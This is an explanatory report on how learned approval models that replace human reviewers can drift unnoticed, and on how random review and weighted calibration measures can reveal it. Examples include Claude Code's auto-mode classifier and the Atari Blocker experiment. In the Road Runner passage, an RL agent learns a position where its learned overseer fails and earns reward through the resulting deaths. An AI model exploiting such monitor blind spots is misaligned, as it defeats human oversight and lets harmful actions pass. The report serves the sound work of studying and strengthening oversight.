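# Detecting drift in a learned approval model after human review is reduced

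## What a learned approval model is and how human review gets reduced

A learned approval model is a machine-learning model that decides, in place of a human reviewer, whether something may go ahead. Its developers train it on past human verdicts to predict whether a reviewer would approve each new case, such as a payment, a post on a website or a command that an AI agent would run on someone's computer. Organisations use these models because human review is slow and expensive, and because most cases are harmless. But when people review fewer cases, they also produce fewer verdicts to check the model against.

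*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses "learned approval" for trained classifiers that replace an overseer in a small simulated world, where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. Heath trains the agent on the classifiers' output. A model that gates live requests makes the same kind of prediction, but its output directly determines whether each request goes ahead.

Take a service that receives 103,000 requests a day. The model approves 100,000 of them automatically and passes the other 3,000 to people.

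### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

The model gives each request a score, which is its estimate of the probability that a careful reviewer would reject the request. The operator picks a threshold, and requests that score below it go through. The rest become escalated cases, which wait for a person, although some systems block them outright instead. The score refers to a careful reviewer because a reviewer in a hurry may approve a request that they would reject with ten minutes to think.

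The model can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a case that it approves and a careful reviewer would reject. A false block is a case that it blocks or escalates and a careful reviewer would approve. Suppose that careful reviewers would reject 1,000 of the day's requests, and that the model catches 900 of these:

| | Model approves | Model escalates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer would approve | 99,900 | 2,100 (false blocks) | 102,000 |
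| Careful reviewer would reject | 100 (misses) | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 103,000 |

The 100 misses are 10% of the requests that deserved rejection, which developers usually publish as the false-negative rate. They are also 0.1% of the automatic approvals, which is the rate someone would measure by checking a random sample of approved requests. People can easily compare one rate with the other by accident.

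The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false block, approving a request with score s has an expected harm of 19s, and escalating it has an expected harm of 1 − s. The two are equal at s = 0.05, so the operator should escalate every request that scores 5% or more.

That calculation only works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the rates at which careful reviewers would reject requests. Of 1,000 requests scored 10%, they would reject about 100. If they would reject 15% of the requests scored 5%, the threshold lets through requests three times as risky as the operator intended. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell good requests from bad. In this example, a model that gave every request a score of 1% would be almost perfectly calibrated despite not distinguishing between them.

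### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change after deployment in the cases, the standard of approval, or the link between them, whether or not it causes more errors. We write x for everything the model sees about a request and y for the verdict of a careful reviewer.

The mix of requests, P(x), can change while the right verdict on any given request stays the same, which is called covariate shift. For example, an office adopts a new cloud service, and the model starts to receive commands that were rare in its training data. The shift may do no harm if the model learned the right rule for these commands, but it had few examples to learn from.

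The share of bad requests can change while good and bad requests each look the same as before, which is called label shift. If the number of requests that deserve rejection rises from 1,000 to 2,000 a day and the model still catches nine in ten, misses double from 100 to 200, even though the model's behaviour on each group is unchanged. Its scores are also now too low for every request. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds of rejection are multiplied by the ratio of the new background odds to the old. When bad cases go from 1% to 2% of requests, that ratio is about 2.02, so a request that was correctly scored at 5% should now score about 9.6%.

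What people would approve can also change, which shifts P(y | x). This is called concept drift. For example, if a company forbids its staff to share code through public websites, some requests that used to be acceptable should now be rejected. The requests and the model's scores look the same as before, so the model's operators will discover the change only if somebody tells them about the new rule or they collect new human verdicts.

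Drift is harmful when it pushes the error rate above the tolerated error rate, τ, beyond which the operator wants an alarm. A rise in misses from 0.1% to 0.2% of approvals is harmful if τ is 0.15% but not if τ is 1%. To notice the rise, the operator needs labels, which are human verdicts on reviewed cases. The review rate, b, is the share of automatically approved cases that people check afterwards. At b = 1%, people check 1,000 of the day's 100,000 approvals. The review rate can fall to near zero in several ways without anyone choosing that rate.

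### Asking only when unsure

One way to reduce human review is to let the system decide when it needs help. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) used a human teacher's demonstrations to teach a simulated car to drive on a busy highway. At each decision, the car either acted alone or paused to request another demonstration.

The learner acts alone only if the situation is close to one the teacher has already demonstrated and the classifier's confidence in its chosen action exceeds a threshold. "Close" means within three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. Confidence alone would not be enough, because a classifier can have high confidence far from any data. Chernova and Veloso give the example of data points arranged in a ring, for which many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

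The algorithm sets the confidence threshold by withholding some of the demonstrations and having the model classify them. For each decision boundary, the threshold is the average confidence of the demonstrations the model got wrong. If it got none wrong, the threshold is zero and the car acts on its own in familiar situations. Because the threshold is an average, some of the misclassified demonstrations will normally have confidence above it. Chernova and Veloso mention the maximum as a more conservative choice.

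The car requests help less often as it learns, and in these runs training ended when the requests stopped. Both versions of the car were still colliding with other cars at that point, while the teacher's collision rate was zero. With a single hand-picked threshold, the car stopped requesting help after 1,008 demonstrations and spent 3.8% of its test drive in contact with other cars. With several automatically set thresholds, it stopped after 504 demonstrations and had a collision rate of 1.9%. Each test lasted 1,000 time steps on one stretch of road, so the two versions differ by only 19 steps, which is weak evidence that one is safer.

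The collisions stopped when the teacher kept watching the car. In the full algorithm, the teacher can also correct an action after the car has taken it, and with these corrections the car reached zero collisions after 703 demonstrations. With corrections alone and no requests from the car, it reached zero after 547, although the experimenters had to slow the simulation from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could keep up.

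When an approval model escalates only the cases it doubts, people review the 3,000 escalated requests and none of the other 100,000. Every miss is among those 100,000, because a miss is a request the model should have escalated but didn't.

### Handing over after a test

People can also hand over approval decisions in one step. They label a set of cases, train the model on some of them, and let it decide alone once it does well enough on the rest. Researchers did this with a "Blocker" that took over from a human overseer in Atari games.

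A good test result is evidence of a low error rate. Suppose the model approves 3,000 held-out requests and careful reviewers find no misses among them. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the day's 100,000 approvals include fewer than 100 misses. This inference is valid only if future requests resemble the test set and the standard for approval stays the same.

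In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two familiar problems with the usual practice of collecting labels, training a model and deploying it. The task may change over time, making the training data less relevant, and the data may contain accidental correlations that don't hold in use. Developers respond by gathering more labels after deployment and by making the training cases as similar as possible to the live ones. Ideally, the training cases would be a random subset of the live ones, though a small one because nobody can label everything.

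### Consulting a person at random

Christiano describes this last arrangement under the name "human in the counterfactual loop". Whenever an autonomous system needs human feedback, it first flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. On heads, the system gives a person the relevant context and asks for an answer, which may arrive long after the decision. On tails, it consults nobody. In both cases, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and acts as though the person had said it.

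As long as the system cannot foresee the coin flip, the "counterfactual" prediction is an ordinary conditional one. The system predicts what the human will say if the coin lands heads. Because consultations are so rare, each can be thorough. One person can take a long time over it, or a whole group can deliberate, and Christiano even suggests putting a democracy in the loop.

Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the probability of human review to zero. The first is that overseers need practice, since a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He considers this a very weak requirement, and it applies to the person rather than to each machine, so a single overseer could cover a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a month. The second is that the system needs training data. A weak system may need regular consultations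 to predict its overseer at all, though many similar systems can share the results. A sophisticated system can get by on very few because it can draw on other evidence. For example, someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without having seen examples of dropped boxes.

Neither reason is about finding out whether the predictor has gone wrong, and the illustrative 0.001% is far too low for that. The service with 103,000 requests a day would consult a person about once a day. If the predictor made 100 misses a day, a person would review one of them about once every 1,000 days. Christiano was writing about future systems that understand people very well, and he expects their prediction errors to be rare. He also acknowledges the main weakness, that the system may mispredict what a person would approve.

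In what Arbital calls counterfactual oversight, people label a random subset of live cases, and the model trains on those labels as they come in. Whether a case will be used for training is settled only after the model has made its decision. If the model cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases that people label and the rest. Christiano argues that a model that behaves well on the labelled cases must therefore behave well on the others too. He considers fully unpredictable selection overkill in most settings, and would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases.

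If every approved request has the same chance b of review, the reviewed requests have on average the same error rate as all approved requests, whichever kind of drift has occurred. This isn't true of the 3,000 escalated cases, because the model selected them for being doubtful. Random selection removes that bias, but the sample may still be too small to reveal errors. When the error rate is 0.1%, a hundred labels a day will usually contain no miss, and a model can look faultless on the labelled cases for weeks. Estimating the error rate this way also assumes that the human's verdict is right.

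### Changing a default

In the last route, a product changes its default, and people stop reviewing without deciding whether any particular model is fit for the job.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, and it used to ask before doing either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission prompts. Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. The 97% rate alone is ambiguous, because most prompts probably concern routine commands that careful reviewers would also approve. Anthropic also cites other tests to support its case, including a study with 1,053 paid testers.

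Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier replaces the human approval prompt. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go through without a check. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do real damage. It first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same material and decides again.

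Adding the second look means fewer harmless actions are blocked but more unauthorised ones are missed. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the quick filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is about nine actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier tested ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Anthropic's current documentation gives Sonnet 5 as the default.

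Auto mode fits the definition of a learned approval model somewhat loosely. It uses a general language model with written rules in its prompt instead of a model fitted to users' past verdicts, and its first stage returns a yes or no rather than a score. But Anthropic describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver, which is the same job a learned approval model does.

The rollout took about seven months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the first two dates below. The August post covers the first change of default and the October announcement, and Anthropic's changelog (2026) records the steps between those two.

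| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan; users turn it on themselves |
| 10 July | General availability in Claude Code |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Default for interactive sessions through third-party cloud providers or with telemetry off |
| 28 September | Default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
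| 29 September | Default for some scripted runs, which have nobody at the keyboard |
| 16 October | Those scripted runs return to manual approval by default |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team, from the following week |

The October reversal brought back fewer human verdicts than it might seem, because people who had chosen a different default keep it, and scripted runs under manual approval deny any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or program to grant it. Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. On 6 November, Anthropic changed what Claude Code does when telemetry or feature flags are off and the company's server can't check an action. Claude Code now asks about or denies the action instead of falling back on a built-in classifier.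 Sessions through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds kept the fallback.

The standard for approval has also changed. The engineering post lists pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions the classifier blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such pushes are allowed by default, subject to checks on their contents. Anyone scoring the classifier against verdicts collected under the older rule would now count some permitted pushes as misses.

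The classifier's reason for blocking an action normally goes back to Claude rather than to a person, and Claude looks for another approach. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users cannot change these limits, and auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the blocked action. Because the trigger counts blocks, it responds both to an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions and to a classifier that has become too strict. A classifier that drifts towards approving too much will block less often, so manual approval will return later or not at all.

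## How drift goes unseen once review falls

In the running example of 103,000 requests a day, the model escalates 900 of the 1,000 bad requests and approves the other 100. Suppose a new kind of bad request appears, such as a command that sends private files out through a tool whose uses in the model's training data were all harmless. It arrives 300 times a day in place of 300 harmless requests, so the total stays the same. The model scores each one at 1%, which is below the operator's 5% threshold, so it approves all 300.

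Reviewers see no difference because they still get 3,000 escalated cases a day and still reject 900 of them. Meanwhile, the number of misses has risen from 100 to 400.

| Daily figure | Before | After | Known without checking approvals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 103,000 | 103,000 | Yes |
| Automatic approvals | 100,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Escalated cases | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Escalated cases that reviewers reject | 900 (30%) | 900 (30%) | Yes |
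| False blocks | 2,100 | 2,100 | Yes |
| Misses | 100 | 400 | No |
| Misses as a share of approvals | 0.1% | 0.4% | No |
| Share of bad requests caught | 90% | 69% | No |

The operator can get the first five rows from ordinary logs and reviewers' verdicts, and none of them changes. The last three depend on the number of misses, which nobody knows unless people check some of the approvals.

Checking a few approvals at random can reveal drift, but slowly. If people check 100 a day (b = 0.1%) and spot every miss among them, the chance of finding at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, before the drift and 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%, after it. After the drift, finding the first miss takes three days on average, and there is a 6% chance of finding none in a week. A single miss is also weak evidence of drift, since people doing the same checks found one about every ten days before it.

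Small samples can also produce misleading figures. If people instead check 100 requests from the whole day's traffic, even before the drift the sample contains no bad requests on 38% of days. On those days, the share of bad requests caught is zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that software often reports this as 0 or 1 by default, which creates artificial jumps in a dashboard. They recommend reporting no value instead.

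Overall figures can also hide errors that move from one group to another. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a fraud detector whose drift shifts wrongly declined payments between customer segments without increasing their total. The overall decline rate was 12.4% before and after the drift, below the alarm limit of 13.0%. Fraud losses rose by about 5%, also too little to raise an alarm. The drift was designed to have this effect, so the simulation shows that overall figures can hide such a change, but not how often this happens.

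### Labels come only from escalated cases

The escalation queue looks the same because the model's score determines which requests get a human verdict. If the operator measures the model only on requests with verdicts, the model appears to catch every bad request, before and after the drift. The model escalated all 900 of the bad requests that reviewers know about.

This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, they will misjudge the accuracy of the cheaper, earlier test.

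The standard example is bail, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through it step by step. A defendant who doesn't post the bail set by a judge stays in jail until trial. Someone in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody learns whether they would have done either if released. Risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict these outcomes, but their developers only have outcome data for defendants who were released.

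An approval model leaves verdicts missing for the requests it classified as safe, much as bail decisions leave outcomes missing for the people who were held. People can still check these requests afterwards, so the gap is easier to fill than in the bail case, but checking them takes reviewers' time.

Fraud teams also review only some cases, and they rely on customers to report some of the fraud they miss. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, and investigators label only those transactions. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), customer reports may take several days, and some customers rarely look at their statements. An approval model for an agent's commands may not even have this source of labels, because nobody complains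 about a leaked file until somebody notices the leak.

Many drift detectors also fail when labels are selective. Prati and de Faria mention two well-known ones, DDM and ADWIN, which monitor a model's error rate over time. In the running example, the operator can calculate that rate only for the escalated cases. Reviewers approve 2,100 of these 3,000 cases each day, so the error rate stays at 70% and neither detector has a change to detect.

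The queue changes much more when familiar bad requests become more common. If they double, as in the earlier example of label shift, the queue grows to about 3,900 cases, and reviewers reject 46% of them instead of 30%. This doubling adds 100 misses a day, whereas the new kind of request adds 300 without changing the queue.

Filling in the missing verdicts with the model's own scores can hide drift. Prati and de Faria use this method for labels that arrive late, counting each case by the model's estimated probabilities until its label comes in. The bias of the estimate depends on how badly calibrated those probabilities are. If the service's scores were calibrated before the drift, the scores of the 100,000 approved requests added up to 100 expected misses. After the drift they add up to about 103, while the true number is 400.

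Another option is to give extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections of this sort often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. In the running example, the new requests have no chance of review, so there are no reviewed cases like them to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing labels. That could work for familiar requests, but it is hard to see how it could for requests no expert has seen.

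### Confident errors that nobody queries

The escalated cases are also the ones the model learns from. Like the car in Confidence-Based Autonomy, the model escalates a case when it is unsure. It scores one of the new requests at 1% and approves it without escalating. No verdict corrects the score, so the next request of the same kind also gets 1%. This can continue as long as such requests arrive.

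Hiring more reviewers won't help detect drift if they only work further down the same list. Suppose the operator doubles the number of reviews by adding the 3,000 highest-scoring approved requests, all of which score above 1%. Reviewers will catch some of the 100 familiar misses and none of the 300 new ones. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen approvals instead, they will find about 12 misses a day, about nine of them of the new kind.

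Operators still have a good reason to send doubtful cases to people first. Reviewers reject 30% of escalated cases but would reject only 0.4% of randomly chosen approvals, so an hour spent on escalated cases stops far more bad requests than an hour of random checks. But random checks can find kinds of bad requests that the model confidently approves.

Researchers who study learning from data streams ran into the same difficulty. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes a strategy that requests labels for cases near the decision boundary, where the model's confidence is lowest. This strategy can miss changes far from the boundary. One remedy is to vary the confidence threshold randomly, so that people occasionally label a high-confidence case. Another is to split incoming cases into two streams, choosing which to label by uncertainty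 in one and at random in the other.

Another advantage of the random stream is that the model's uncertainty doesn't affect which cases are labeled. When labels are requested for cases the model is uncertain about, the selection changes as the model learns. A drift detector that receives only these labels may be unable to distinguish drift from this change in selection.

Confident errors can go unnoticed even if nothing drifts. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) presents an algorithm that requests most of its labels for "known unknowns", the cases it has identified as unsettled. The settled cases are never guaranteed to be right, so it also samples the whole space in the background.

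### When the agent being judged changes

The approval model can help to create new requests if they come from a system that learns, because an agent that benefits from a wrongly approved action can learn to repeat it. People adapt in the same way. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a cycle in which fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the detection system's decisions.

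Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, observed this happening in the Atari experiment with the "Blocker". They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. They wanted the agents to learn each game without ever causing what they defined as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen.
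- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent loses a life on Level 1.

For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions. They set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophic actions, although this meant blocking more safe ones. The Blocker then took over, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

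Agents with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A learned overseer can therefore still work after a large change in the agent, at least when the rule is as simple as keeping a paddle away from one edge.

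Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment repeated part of Level 1, where it could earn more points than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and the death rate stayed very low early in training. After about 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looks so different from the others. The death rate rose almost to 0.005 deaths per frame, the rate without oversight.

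The agent explored at random and didn't need to know anything about the Blocker. Deaths that the Blocker failed to prevent earned the agent more points, so they became more common. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker for wrong labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

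The Blocker began to fail when the agent's behaviour moved to a part of the game where the Blocker was wrong, though the classifier itself had not changed. A test at the handover could easily have missed the problem, because the agent hadn't yet learned to go there. The researchers discovered the failure because the game records every death. An operator who saw only the Blocker's decisions would have seen ordinary approvals.

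The experiment provides limited evidence about drift. The researchers fixed the failure by correcting old labels, which suggests that labelling errors caused much of it and the agent's exploration exposed them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labelling errors from that of the exploration. The games are also simple, and the researchers chose only catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment.

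Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further periods of oversight as one way to deal with a changing agent. They also estimated how long it takes to collect labels. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and there was one catastrophe for every 166 frames. The Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so the labelling took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of human time. Finding bad behaviour therefore takes longer as an agent improves, even though the overseer may still need new examples.

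Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained Blockers in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to cross an island without falling into the water. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, Blockers caught 96% or 100% of bad actions in a held-out test, depending on which kind of agent had produced the training data. Yet a standard learning agent had 157 catastrophes with a Blocker and 188 without one. If the Blocker had caught 96% of bad actions during the agent's training, the number of catastrophes should have fallen much further. Prakash and colleagues don't identify the reason, and a change in the agent's behaviour is only one possibility.

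### Feedback models that go stale

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then train the language model, known as the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. As the policy changes, its responses become less and less like the ones people compared.

In a familiar pattern, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes this to the policy's responses shifting away from those the reward model was trained on. Let L(θ) be the error of a reward model with parameters θ on the current policy's responses. Let θ° be the parameters that best fit the original policy's responses, and θ* those that best fit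 the current policy's responses. By definition, L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*). If the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, θ° and θ* will generally differ, and more labels on the original policy's responses won't close the gap.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is relatively likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a small model, this raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model scored the summaries in place of human judges. The method requires the probability of each response under both the old policy and the new one, which a service that receives requests from outside wouldn't normally have.

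Even within a single decision, the actions a feedback model evaluates can become unlike those it was trained on. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a model to replace a person who gives a robot directions such as "more to the left". The robot uses the model's advice to adjust a planned action several times before acting. Each adjustment takes the action further from those the trainer commented on, so the advice becomes less reliable. To address this, Schiavi and colleagues collect new feedback on the adjusted actions, and they can also limit how far an action may move from the original plan. In most of their experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of a person.

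Evidence also comes from the AI characters that millions of people use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the chat models behind them. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' preferences 72.5% of the time on that month's batch. Its accuracy fell to between 55.8% and 57.5% on the batches from October to December, where guessing would give 50%.

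These figures can't isolate the effect of the changing policy, because the batches also differed in their users and conversations, and Meta adjusted some of its annotation questions over time. But the practical result for someone relying on the September model is the same whatever the cause.

The twelfth version of the chat model is a clearer case of a policy moving beyond the range where its reward model is accurate. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's responses higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But when Meta tested the version on real users, one of its two main measures of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model. Engagement differs from approval, but the reward model was still a proxy for people's reactions, and it predicted them incorrectly.

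A good result on a fixed test set doesn't rule out drift. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models that reason before judging creative writing with ones that judge it immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test set at every size studied, but the ranking often reversed when the researchers used the judges to train another model.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a changing policy can also make reward scores miscalibrated, but this doesn't always happen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct while a policy with 1.7 billion parameters trained on its scores. Over 25,600 answers per run, the judge's average score stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap didn't grow. This is evidence against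 assuming that every learned judge will become less calibrated as the policy changes. But training lasted only 100 steps, and the questions had an answer key, so "correct" was much more clearly defined than "a careful reviewer would approve".

### Retraining on the model's own approvals

Retraining a stale model can work well if people label the new cases. Meta's reward model with data up to November 2024 scored 61.9% on the December batch, and its successor scored 74.2% after training on the December labels. But human labels are expensive, and the approval service produces 100,000 approvals a day that look like free training data.

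Suppose the operator treats every approved request as good unless somebody complains. At first, the model gives the new kind of request a 1% chance of being bad, as if it had seen 100 similar requests and one had been bad. On the first day it approves 300 more. All of them are bad, but no person looks at them and nobody complains, so the training pipeline records them as good. If the model updates by simple counting, its estimate falls to 1 in 400, or 0.25%. After a week of 300 such approvals a day, all bad and unreviewed, the estimate is 1 in 2,200, or about 0.05%.

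Retraining has also made the error harder to find. If the operator had lowered the threshold from 5% to 0.5% at the start, the new requests would have gone to reviewers. After a week of retraining, they would pass even the lower threshold. A real neural network doesn't update by counting, and the 3,000 daily human verdicts might pull the score back up if some of the escalated cases were similar enough to the new requests. But the model's own approvals can't correct its mistake, because each one repeats it.

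Direct evidence for this loop is thin. *ARMS* (2020), which describes a system for managing fraud-detection rules, warns that training on automatically declined transactions "creates a feedback loop". The researchers therefore counted a transaction as fraud only if an analyst had confirmed it or the customer had reversed the charge. Their warning is about false blocks, which are even harder to correct in fraud detection because a declined payment never goes through, so there is no outcome to show it was legitimate.

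In the closest experiment, Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples new responses from the current policy, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. It did worse than leaving the reward model alone in three of four comparisons. In the only comparison with repeated runs, the win rate was 57.1% with synthetic labels and 62.9% without, but the results with synthetic labels varied by almost ten percentage points between runs. The researchers also had to write their own version of the method because they found no public code. These results give some reason to doubt that synthetic labels can replace human ones, but they don't show how quickly an approval model would reinforce its own errors.

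## Measuring calibration from the cases people still review

Suppose people now check a random 1% of approvals as well as every escalated case. In the running example, after the new kind of bad request appears, they review 3,000 escalated requests and 1,000 of the 100,000 approvals each day. They reject 900 of the escalated requests and, on an average day, four of the approvals.

That is 904 rejections in 4,000 reviews, or 22.6%. But only 1,300 of the day's 103,000 requests, or 1.26%, are bad. The raw figure is about 18 times too high because three-quarters of the reviewed requests come from a queue where the model sends low-confidence requests.

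### Weighting the verdicts

The operator can correct this by weighting each verdict by one over the request's chance of review. Every escalated request gets a review, so its verdict counts once. An approved request had a 1 in 100 chance, so its verdict counts 100 times. Let yᵢ be 1 if the reviewer rejects request i and 0 otherwise, and let qᵢ be its chance of review. Then, adding up over the reviewed requests:

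estimated number of bad requests = Σ yᵢ / qᵢ = 900/1 + 4/0.01 = 1,300

This estimate is right on average. A bad request with probability q of being reviewed adds 1/q to the total if someone reviews it and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds q × 1/q = 1. This holds regardless of how the model works or why a request is bad, as long as every request has some chance of review and the system records that chance. If the operator raises the review rate from 1% to 5% for approvals that involve a particular tool, each of those verdicts should count 20 times instead of 100.

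Leaving out the weights can also make a badly calibrated model look good. The scores add up to 900 expected rejections for the 3,000 escalated requests and about one for the 1,000 sampled approvals. The model therefore predicts about 901 rejections among the reviewed requests, and reviewers make 904. An operator who compared these totals would conclude that the model was almost perfectly calibrated.

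### Observed over expected rejections

The simplest measure of calibration divides the number of rejections by the number the model predicted:

O/E = (Σ yᵢ / qᵢ) / Σ sᵢ

The sum in the numerator covers the reviewed requests. The denominator is the sum of the scores, s, of all 103,000 requests, which the operator knows without any reviews. In the running example, the scores still add up to about 1,000 after the drift, so O/E is about 1.3. A value above 1 means that the scores are too low on average. Some papers, including *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), use E/O instead, so a published 1.3 may mean that the scores are too high on average.

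The estimate of 1.3 depends on four sampled misses, each of which adds 0.1 to the ratio. Four misses in 1,000 reviews give a 95% confidence interval of 0.11% to 1.02% for the miss rate, or roughly 110 to 1,020 misses among the day's approvals. O/E could therefore range from 1.01 to 1.92. The 900 rejections in the queue don't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes entirely from the approvals nobody checked.

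A single day's sample can falsely suggest drift or fail to show it. Before the drift, when there were 100 misses a day, reviewers would find four or more in their sample on 1.9% of days. After the drift, they would find at most one on 9% of days, which would put the estimated ratio for those days at 1.0 or lower.

Using more days of reviews narrows the intervals. If reviewers find 28 misses in a week, the estimate is between about 266 and 578 misses a day, and O/E is between 1.16 and 1.47. These intervals are valid only if the operator fixed the period in advance, rather than checking every day and stopping at the first alarming figure.

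O/E can also equal 1.0 while the model fails. Suppose the company starts allowing something it used to forbid, so reviewers now reject only 600 of the escalated requests. With the 400 misses, there are again 1,000 bad requests, and O/E returns to 1.0. The scores are too high in the queue and too low among the approvals, and the two errors cancel. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore treat agreement on average as the least demanding of four levels of calibration.

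### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows where the scores are wrong. The operator sorts requests into bands by score and plots the rejection rate in each band against the average score. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

To continue the example, suppose that the scores fall into four bands and that every request in a band has the same score. After the drift, a day looks like this:

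| Score | Requests | Expected rejections | Actual number bad | Actual rate | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 94,700 | 20 | 20 | 0.02% | 947 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 23 | 320 | 13.9% | 23 |
| 2% | 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 2% | 30 |
| 30% (escalated) | 3,000 | 900 | 900 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Total | 103,000 | 1,003 | 1,300 | 1.26% | 4,000 |

Three points lie on the diagonal, but the point for the 1% band is far above it. The operator has to detect this gap from about 23 reviews a day in that band, around three of which end in rejection.

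Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each band k, take the gap between the average score and the rejection rate, then average the gaps in proportion to the number of requests:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |rejection rateₖ − average scoreₖ|

Here that is 297 unexpected rejections divided by 103,000 requests, or 0.0029. An error of 0.29 percentage points looks excellent even though the model's misses have just quadrupled, because bad requests are so rare that even a large relative error in predicting them barely affects the average.

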